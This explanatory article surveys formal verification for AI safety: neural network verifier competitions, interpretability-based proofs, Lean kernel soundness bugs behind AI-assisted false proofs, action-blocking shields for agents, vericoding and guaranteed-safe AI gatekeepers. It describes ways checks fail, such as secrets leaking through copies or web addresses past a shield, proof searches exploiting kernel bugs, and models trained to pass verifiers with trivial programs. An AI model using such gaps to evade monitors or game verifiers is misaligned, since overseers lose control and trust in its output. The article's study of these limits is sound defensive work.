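| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 100 seconds | 127 / 33 / 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 20 minutes on average | 18 / 0 / 0 |

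α,β-CROWN easily handled the largest network in the table but failed to settle more than a third of the problems about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The comparison is not quite fair, because the organisers of the transformer problems had removed those that a simple method could already prove. But the number of parameters is clearly a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on how wide a range of inputs the proof has to cover and what operations the network performs. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products badly.

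Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained this way to sort small photos into ten categories. One of them labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the label was correct and α,β-CROWN could prove that it would stay the same if every pixel value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps labelled only 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN produced proofs for 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of the images for one network.

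*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes results showing that, for networks in general, there exists another network that behaves almost the same and can be verified with interval bounds. However, the known way of constructing this second network probably makes it exponentially large.

### When the verifier is wrong

A bug in a verifier can lead it to produce a false proof. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one. A new tool called Agate gave 955 of the 1,135 such answers, and its author blames its poor result partly on a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, so most of these answers were probably not false proofs.

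But the total could also be too low. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems, so the organisers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool claimed 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose unsound verifiers, because its designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples. ACT may have a much better method, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The competition also includes problems with known answers, and others in which the designers have planted hard-to-find counterexamples, but these test only part of what a verifier does.

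The second-place tool, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. Anyone who relies on an AI-written verifier's proofs has to trust a large program that people may not have read closely. Certificates would remove much of this problem, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. For now, the competition requires evidence only for counterexamples, which the organisers check by running the network.

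Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers treat a network as if it used exact numbers, but real computers round at every step, and the result can depend on the hardware and the order of the calculations. Near the edge of the safe set, a network could therefore cross a limit on a real computer even if it never does so with exact arithmetic. The competition's rules allow for this. If a counterexample breaks the property only when the organisers allow an output error of up to 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points, but a rival that claimed a proof is not penalised. The developers of another tool, PyRAT, say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

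### What would the property be for a language model?

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. One with 200 billion would be about 1,450 times as large as VGGNet16. Better algorithms and hardware could narrow this gap, as they did for ACAS Xu, but they would not help with the more basic problem that nobody can write down the set Y for most of what people want from a language model.

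Even for images, researchers prove a substitute for the property they want. They prove that a label stays the same when the pixels change slightly, which doesn't show that the label is right or how the network will label a new photo of the same object from another angle. Seshia and colleagues observe that in machine learning, a set of labelled examples is often the only specification. The examples define correct behaviour for a finite number of inputs, while a formal specification has to define it for every input.

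Robustness, the usual substitute, works less well for text. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest that a robust generative model could be one that gives similar outputs for similar inputs. But adding "not" to a request can reverse its meaning, so a good model should sometimes answer very differently after a small change. Two prompts may also ask for the same harmful thing in entirely different words.

Some properties can be stated exactly. For example, a developer could define Y as all outputs that don't contain a certain password. But a model could satisfy this and still reveal the password by spelling it backwards or describing it. A rule against "helping with a crime" can't be stated exactly, because whether a text helps depends on who reads it and what they already know.

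The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest to verifying a safety property of language. Their designers wanted a chatbot to recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether it is a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, turned these into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier had to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

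α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, but 61% had counterexamples. Some of these may be points in the box that don't correspond to any sentence, so they may never matter in practice. On the other hand, a successful proof doesn't cover a paraphrase that falls outside the box. It also treats the language model's output as given, although that model is far larger and more complicated than the classifier.

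Seshia and colleagues identify five obstacles to verified AI: modelling the environment, specifying the property, modelling systems that learn, making the proof search fast enough, and designing systems to be correct from the start. VNN-COMP mostly measures progress on the speed of proof search, which often interacts with the other four obstacles. For example, if a model of road traffic allows other cars to behave in any way, an accident is always possible, and the verifier will report counterexamples that are useless in practice. With a narrower model, the proof may leave out something that happens on a real road.

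They prefer to verify the components of a large system separately and combine the results, which is difficult when it is hard to specify what a component, such as a car's object detector, should do. A system that keeps learning also needs new proofs as it changes. Dolcetti and colleagues write that a model needs to be verified only once as long as it stays the same, so verification suits an aircraft controller better than a chatbot that its developer updates every few months.

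### Proofs built on an understanding of the network

Most verifiers work on a network without any explanation of what it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by using explanations from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. If a network computes something simple in a complicated way, a proof that uses the simple description should be able to skip most of the detail.

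The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. This task has only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could also run a model on all of them and compare the results. When they examined how the models worked, they found that attention increased exponentially with the size of the number, and that the models then copied the number that received the most attention, while the order of the numbers hardly mattered.

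They turned this explanation into 102 ways of proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Some skip more of the calculation than others:

| Proof | What it checks | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every possible input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Only sequences with at most three different numbers, taking the worst case over their order | 34 million | 95.31% |
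| Sub-cubic | Still fewer cases, using more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Cutting the computation further weakens the guarantee much more, because the explanation is only approximately true. Each model also contains small irregularities that the researchers could not explain, and a proof has to assume that these do as much damage as possible.

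This becomes a serious problem in larger networks. Suppose ten parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of 0.1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. A proof that doesn't account for how the errors combine must allow for a total of 1. With many layers, the allowance can grow until the proof guarantees nothing, even though the real errors stay small. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key challenge for the method.

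The guarantee also differs from those in the competition because it covers average accuracy over all inputs. A bound of 95.31% therefore allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers and does not identify which inputs produce them. The method could use any other measure of performance that has a formal specification, but someone would still have to write that specification, which is difficult for a language model. The method would also need an exact description of how often each prompt occurs, which was simple here because every sequence was equally likely.

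*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical study of interpretability, discusses compact proofs and their successors as a way to test explanations. A researcher converts an explanation into a verifier program, then measures how strong a bound the program proves and how much computation it needs. A good explanation should give a strong bound with little computation. This is less ambitious than proving a model safe, but it gives interpretability researchers a strict standard, because a vague or wrong explanation won't produce a useful bound.

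In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to a real language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They studied attention heads, the components that determine which other words in the text the model draws on at each position. Earlier researchers had identified two heads that attend to a previous occurrence of the same word. Zhang and colleagues asked whether these heads would still do so if the numbers that represent the words changed slightly.

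One head attended to the right word in all 60 test sentences, and the proof method confirmed that it would still do so under any change of up to 0.0005 in each number. The other head attended to the right word in 36 sentences, but the method could confirm that this would hold under such changes for only one of them. Attention on the original sentences alone would not have revealed how much less stable the second head was.

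These results concern the first layer, where the bounds are fully analytical. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, so the guarantee depends on that estimate being large enough. Their searches found no counterexample, but that doesn't prove the estimate is large enough. The method was also much less effective on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. It certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples showed that at most 90.9% could be certified, and it took about 45 minutes per sample.

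The range of inputs a certificate covers is also very small. Using a smaller language model, Zhang and colleagues calculated that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest single-word substitution. A certificate at that scale covers the original sentence and slight distortions of its internal representation, but no other sentence a user could type.

### Estimating rare outputs

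Even if nobody can prove that a harmful output never occurs, it would be useful to know how rare it is. By the rule of three, ordinary testing would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a billion.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has looked for other methods. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small transformer language models would choose a particular unlikely word, or piece of a word, as their next output. The inputs were drawn at random from an exactly specified distribution.

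One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output, draws them more often than they would naturally occur, and gives each one less weight to correct for this. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't need any examples of the rare output. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the scores the model gives to possible outputs, and fits a probability distribution to them. The estimate is the share of that distribution in which the rare output has the highest score.

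Suppose a model produces a harmful output whenever an internal score passes a threshold. In 10,000 ordinary runs the score never comes close, but it seems to follow a normal distribution, with the threshold six standard deviations above the average. Under that distribution, the estimated probability of a harmful output in an ordinary run would be about one in a billion.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and that both did better than plain sampling. Neither method gives a sound bound. In the example, the 10,000 runs show only the middle of the distribution. If a rare phrase in the prompt activates a separate mechanism that raises the score, the true rate could be far higher than one in a billion, and the ordinary runs would contain no sign of it. Importance sampling could detect this, but only if its search found prompts containing the phrase.

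## Can an AI's work be checked by proof or by fixed rules?

For many tasks, a checker can examine the program, proof or proposed action an AI produces, without anyone having to prove anything about the AI itself. This works even if the AI is unreliable or adversarial, but only if the checker is reliable and someone can state exactly what would make the output correct.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

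George Necula and Peter Lee developed a method like this at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1990s. They wanted an operating system to run a stranger's program at full speed inside its own most privileged part. Their example was a packet filter, a small program that looks at each packet of data arriving from a network and decides whether to keep it. A faulty filter could overwrite the operating system's memory, so in proof-carrying code the stranger has to supply a proof that it won't:

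1. The host, which is the computer that will run the program, publishes a safety policy. A packet filter may read the packet and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, and may jump only forwards, which guarantees that it eventually stops.
2. The producer writes the program.
3. A fixed procedure goes through the program and writes down what must be true for each instruction to obey the policy. Together these conditions form one logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
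4. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the program.
5. The host works out the formula again from the program it received. A small checker then confirms that every step of the proof follows a permitted rule and that the proof ends in that formula.
6. If the check succeeds, the host runs the program without monitoring it.

Suppose the policy guarantees that every packet has at least 64 bytes, numbered from 0, and one instruction reads byte 23. The condition is that 23 < n for every packet length n ≥ 64, which is easy to prove because 23 < 64 ≤ n. If the instruction reads byte 80 instead, the condition becomes 80 < n, which is false for a 64-byte packet, so no valid proof exists. The producer can fix the program by making it check that the packet has more than 80 bytes before it reads byte 80. The condition then has to hold only when the check succeeds, so it is easy to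 prove.

If someone alters the program on its way to the host, the formula changes too. The host then rejects the program unless the old proof also proves the new formula, in which case the altered program still obeys the policy. The host therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program or why, which makes the method attractive for AI.

The policy covers memory and stopping, however. A filter that threw away every packet would pass.

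### Relying on a small kernel

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean, one of the most widely used, is also a programming language. People and AI systems rarely write a Lean proof out in full. They use tactics, programs that construct parts of a proof, and large libraries of earlier results. All this software may contain bugs, but an accidental bug in a tactic usually does no harm because the tactic must produce an explicit proof, which Lean's kernel checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with only what is needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic.

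In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If someone applies this function to a proof of A, the kernel works out that the result has type B and accepts it as a proof of B. If they apply it to a proof of a different statement, C, the types don't match and the kernel rejects it, however clever or plausible the argument seems.

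This allows people to accept proofs that are too long to read. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A reader has to check that the Lean version of that line, including the definitions it uses, means the same thing, but can rely on the kernel to check the proof.

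Lean's manual sets out four levels of checking for people who receive a proof from somebody else:

| Check | What it adds | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of the statement | The proof may rest on unfinished proofs or false assumptions in imported files |
| A list of axioms | Shows every unproved assumption, including imported ones | A program may have added theorems without sending them through the kernel |
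| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | A determined attacker may have changed how Lean reads the statement, or compromised the computer |
| comparator | Builds the proof in isolation and compares its theorem with one written in a trusted environment | The kernel, the logic, comparator, the isolation or the trusted statement may be faulty |

The manual reserves comparator for high-risk cases, such as proof competitions with large prizes. But it also puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. This seems reasonable even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, because a search for anything the kernel will accept can turn up something that exploits a kernel bug instead of a valid proof.

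### False proofs that got through

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians have been trying to settle the question for nearly a century. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof only because it failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition.

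Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the bug made it possible to "prove" any statement. The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, according to their post-mortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Comparator offered no protection because it used the same kernel, according to the release notes of Lean (2026).

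The usual defence against such bugs is to recheck the proof with an independently written kernel, and Lean has several. Lean's developers say that when two kernels give different results, this reveals bugs that neither would have caught alone. Yet Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. That version didn't have the official kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. Nanoda's author had already fixed the second bug, so the current version would have rejected the false proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

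Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million, and their errors are unrelated. Both would then accept only one faulty proof in a trillion. That is a good estimate for accidental mistakes but a poor one for a search designed to get past both kernels, because it only has to find one bug in each and can exploit both in a single proof.

Kernels can also share a bug. Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean, was vulnerable to the Collatz bug because its author had copied the relevant part of the official design. Official kernels up to version 4.33.0 accepted another false proof, recorded in Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, while kernels that independently worked out the crucial step rejected it. Of the 18 checkers on that page, which include a corrected official kernel, 12 now reject the proof, four accept it, and two give no verdict.

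Strong AI models are making these bugs easier to find. On July 22, three days before Kumar published his proof, Lean released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting the bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so comparator users were safe. Lean's notes for a later release list fixes for several soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof. According to the notes, some of the bugs also affected comparator unless the user added an external checker.

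Software beneath the kernel can be wrong too. Trail of Bits, a security company, was using GPT-5.6 to test a code-review tool when it found that the compiled code for one of Lean's text-handling functions gave different results from the function's logical definition. A proof that used both results could derive a contradiction, and the company used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. The list of axioms showed that the proof relied on the compiler, so the second check in the table would have warned a reader.

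Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle. Researchers can try to prove a kernel correct, but they then have to trust whatever checks that proof. Carneiro, who wrote Lean4Lean, has proved parts of a kernel correct and found one soundness bug in the process.

Proof kernels still have an advantage over verifiers that rely on judgment because once someone finds a kernel bug, the developers can usually fix it for every later proof. Anyone who has kept the old proofs can also recheck them with the corrected kernel. Anthropic's attempts in March to correct its permission classifier did not produce a comparable fix.

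### Proof by random questions

A Lean proof is complete before the kernel starts to check it. In an interactive proof, the verifier instead asks a prover random questions, and the prover may be far more capable than the verifier and may be lying. In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson (2021) suggests using interactive proofs to check advanced AI and illustrates the method with a textbook example about two wallets.

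The prover claims that one wallet is red and the other green. The verifier is colour-blind and can't tell them apart. She puts both behind her back, randomly switches them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks which is which. A prover who sees the colours always answers correctly, while one who sees no difference has to guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is (1/2)^k, which is just under one in a million for 20 rounds.

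Ordinary testing would need about three million trials without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below one in a million. Twenty rounds are enough here because a false claim has a 50% chance of failing in every round, whereas a faulty AI system may fail only on one rare input. The rounds are also independent, unlike many test prompts, because the verifier chooses at random each time.

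The protocol works only if the prover cannot see or predict the switches. Even then, passing shows only that the prover can tell the wallets apart. A prover who had noticed a scratch on one wallet would pass every round without seeing any colour. One in a million is the chance that a false claim passes, not the chance that a claim is false given that it passed. If only one claim in a million were true, the verifier would accept about one false claim for every true one.

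Interactive proofs can also handle claims that have no known short certificate, such as the claim that no choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. This is the kind of claim that makes proofs about neural networks so hard. In the protocol, the prover states how many choices satisfy the list, and the verifier asks about a series of simpler, randomly chosen versions. If the original number is false, the prover will almost certainly have to keep giving false answers to stay consistent, until the verifier reaches a version simple enough to check directly and catches the false answer. The verifier's work stays manageable, but the prover has to count the solutions, and nobody knows a fast way to do that in general.

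To apply the method to AI safety, Carlson says, someone must choose a property, express it in a form that an interactive proof can handle, find a suitable protocol and supply the random numbers. Supplying the random numbers is the easiest step. Carlson acknowledges that the field lacks a precise definition of "safety", and suggests turning the axioms and rules of an AI's control system into prime numbers so that a verifier could use number theory on them. But a trained network doesn't consist of axioms and rules, so the one-in-a-million guarantee can't be applied until someone finds a better way to express the property.

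### Enforcing a rule while the AI works

An agent that runs commands on a computer may never produce finished work that a checker could examine before it takes effect. A program can instead check each action before the computer carries it out and block any that would break a rule. Researchers call this shielding. The shield can work without predicting the agent's behavior, as long as it keeps a record of what the agent has done.

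Take the rule "no network send after a secret file has been read". The shield needs to remember only one fact:

| Has the agent read a secret file? | Next action | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|
| No | Reads an ordinary file | Allows it |
| No | Sends data over the network | Allows it |
| No | Reads a secret file | Allows it and changes "no" to "yes" |
| Yes | Reads any file | Allows it |
| Yes | Sends data over the network | Blocks it |

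It is easy to prove that this works. The first time the agent reads a secret file, the answer changes to "yes". No action changes it back, and while it is "yes" the shield blocks every send. So no sequence of actions can contain a secret read followed by a successful send. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence or intentions, so it holds for any agent, from a simple script to the most capable model.

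It does assume that every action goes through the shield, and that the shield correctly recognises secret files and network sends. Neither is simple to recognise. For instance, requesting a web page is also a send, because the address can contain data. The shield also has to track where secrets are copied. If the agent copies a password into an ordinary file, another agent that never opened the original could read the copy and send it, so the shield should treat the copy as secret too.

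The rule also blocks a lot of harmless work. An agent that reads a password to log in to a database can't then download a software library, even if the two tasks are unrelated. A shield could allow messages that don't contain the secret, but it would then have to decide whether a message reveals the secret in disguised form. That brings back the problem of defining when a text reveals a password. If the designer gives this decision to an AI model, the shield relies on the model's judgement instead of a fixed rule. Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a model's judgement.

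A shield can keep an agent from doing something forbidden, but it can't make the agent do its job. The computer scientist Fred Schneider showed around 2000 that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite moment. "Never send after reading a secret" meets this condition, but "answer every customer eventually" doesn't, because however long a customer has waited, the answer could still come.

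### How well AI writes verified programs

Proof-carrying code never became common for ordinary software, largely because proofs take so much work to write. AI could change this. Vericoding means having an AI model write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications and tested how often off-the-shelf language models could produce a program that the verifier accepted:

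| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust) | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model usually has to supply more of it, which probably explains part of the difference. The problem sets also differ, so the rates aren't a direct comparison of the languages. Adding a plain-English description made no significant difference. On the narrower task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. These results date from September 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

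Because the verifier rejects the failures, the user loses only computing time and can try again, although further attempts won't help with problems beyond the model's ability. A 27% success rate would be terrible for unverified code, because the user would have to find out which programs were wrong.

In a larger project, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing it gives back the original. The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes removing the proofs and documentation and asking a Claude agent to find faults in the remaining code. The agent ran the code about 105 million times on automatically generated inputs.

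It found no memory faults in the verified code, which is impressive because such faults have been common in compression software for decades. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on. It also found that a small malformed archive could crash lean-zip because of a bug in the code that reads archive files, for which nobody had written any theorems.

The theorem about compression is also weaker than it first appears. A program whose compressor and decompressor both left the data unchanged would satisfy it. Lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format, but a user who saw only this theorem wouldn't know that the program compressed anything.

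### What "sorted" leaves out

The same problem arises with a task as simple as sorting a list. Suppose someone asks an AI for a sorting program and specifies only that no item in the output may be larger than the one after it. A useless program that always returns an empty list can be validly proved to meet this specification, because an empty list has no items to be out of order.

The obvious repair is to require that the output contain the same items as the input, but it matters how one writes this down. If the input is [3, 1, 3], the specification gets stricter as follows:

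| Requirements | Some outputs that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | [ ], [7, 8], [1, 3], [1, 3, 3] |
| Also, every output item occurs in the input | [ ], [1, 3], [1, 1, 1], [1, 3, 3] |
| Also, every input item occurs in the output | [1, 3], [1, 1, 3], [1, 3, 3] |
| Also, each item occurs equally often in both | [1, 3, 3] only |

The Dafny specification described in *Intent Formalization* stops at the second row, a mistake that expert reviewers missed. A specification that stops at the third row allows a program to lose one of the 3s, which could be serious if the list contained payments.

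A verifier can't detect this, because the program does meet its specification. The danger is greater with an AI than with a human programmer, who would normally understand what "sort" means and write a sorting program even if the specification allowed less. Training an AI system to get programs past a verifier can push it toward returning the empty list, since that program is shorter and the proof is easier.

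People can test a specification before relying on it by giving it outputs they know are wrong and seeing whether it rejects them. For sorting whole numbers, they can also prove that exactly one output satisfies the specification for each input, so no wrong answer is accepted. This works because sorting has one right answer, but most tasks people give an AI have no single right answer. Even the complete sorting specification doesn't limit how long the program takes.

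Contradictions in a specification cause a different problem. If a specification applies only to inputs that are both greater and less than zero, every program satisfies it, because no such input exists. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that specifications in the vericoding benchmark are not always complete or consistent, and that many began as automatic translations. Some programs counted as successes on the benchmark may therefore satisfy a specification that is itself wrong.

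### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should suit this approach better, because mathematicians already state their claims exactly. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

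Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which takes the figure from OpenAI's repository. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

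The number of problems the model attempted matters much more for the unchecked results than for the checked ones. Suppose it had produced plausible but wrong proofs for 3,000 problems, and a reviewer missed 1% of the errors. The published collection would contain 30 false results. A sound kernel would reject every wrong proof, however many the model tried. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but Infobae reports that he is concerned about the ones without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

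Human reviewers can't easily check the manuscripts that lack Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a Lean expert, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

A Lean proof can also establish something other than what the reader thinks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that the two don't match. For example, one estimate is stronger in the paper than in the Lean code. The kernel had checked the Lean version, so its check didn't establish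 that the paper's argument was correct.

This is less damaging than the empty list. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, the result is still proved, but mathematicians who want to understand why it is true can't assume the kernel has checked the paper's explanation.

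## Can an AI's effects on the physical world be proved safe?

A shield can stop an agent from sending data after it has read a secret, because that rule concerns only the agent's actions. Other rules concern the consequences of actions, such as a rule that a drone must not hurt anyone or that a controller must keep the power grid running. To prove that an action obeys such a rule, a verifier needs a world model that describes what the action could lead to.

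David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 colleagues built a research proposal around this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, so its developer should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

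### World model, specification and verifier

The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns what could happen next. Formally, m(s, a) is a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI observes. Using a set allows the model to leave unknown probabilities open. For example, if nobody knows how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road, the set can cover every probability from 0 to 1.

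The safety specification ψ gives a score between 0 and 1 to a policy π (the AI's way of choosing actions) in a world model m. The score could be the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues write that, ideally, the public would decide through collective deliberation how much risk to accept.

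The word "guaranteed" is used for results of very different strength, from a formal proof to an estimate. A verifier that only estimates a bound on the probability of a violation can qualify, as long as its estimate approaches the right answer with more computing time. But the estimate could still be far too low when someone relies on it. For a strong guarantee, the verifier must at least show how much it has left unchecked when it stops.

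World models vary just as much, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks them by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, which people test against scientific models |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
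| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

One system can mix levels, for example by modeling its own sensors rigorously and the people around it much more loosely.

A gatekeeper puts the three components to work. It stands between the AI and the world and lets through only actions that the verifier has certified:

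1. The AI proposes an action or a plan.
2. The verifier looks for a proof, or checks one that the AI has supplied, that the proposal meets the specification in the world model.
3. If there is a valid proof, the gatekeeper lets the proposal through. A proof may cover only the next hour, in which case the AI needs a new one when the hour is up.
4. If there is no valid proof, the gatekeeper blocks the proposal, and a simpler backup system takes over if doing nothing would be dangerous.

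This extends proof-carrying code from a computer's memory to the outside world. As before, nobody has to understand the AI that made the proposal.

The specification is harder to extend. Dalrymple and colleagues describe eight possible applications. In one, translating a program into another language, the specification can be exact because the new program must do the same as the old one. In another, a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which somebody would still have to express mathematically.

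### The claim that nothing else will do

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that building systems that provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They want to control an AGI's actions because its computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. Even an AI that nobody understands could be required to prove that its recommendations are safe.

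If a "guarantee" means a proof, Tegmark and Omohundro's claim is close to true by definition, and it doesn't show that AGI without a proof would be unsafe. They distinguish between AGI turning out to be safe and humanity having very good reason to expect that it will, and their argument is about the second. The subtitle of their paper, "the only path to controllable AGI", goes further than this argument supports.

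Both of them also signed a later, more modest proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability, and notes that a guarantee may not require a separate world model. Researchers might instead extract a readable policy from a trained network and prove properties of that policy. This could be harder, because a policy can be more complex than a model of the world it acts in, as in chess, where the rules are much simpler than a policy for playing well.

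However, the rules of chess are complete and known. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument depends on people being able to describe the world just as completely. They say that people can precisely model physical, digital and even social systems.

### A correct proof with a wrong number in it

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant, and the world model gives each step a 0.001 chance of causing harm. The chance of harm over 100 steps is at most the sum of the chances for each step, so the verifier proves that the risk is at most 0.1. If the true chance is 0.002 per step and the steps are independent, the risk is actually 1 − 0.998^100, or about 0.18. The proof is valid, and a proof checker would accept it even after an accident, but its bound is wrong because it assumes the world model's figure of 0.001.

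In this example the model is slightly wrong at every step. A model can also be right almost all the time and badly wrong now and then. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a formula for this case. Suppose the chance that the model fails at any step, given that it has held so far, is at most ε. An AI that is provably safe in the model will then stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n:

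| Chance of model failure per step (ε) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.5% | 36.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

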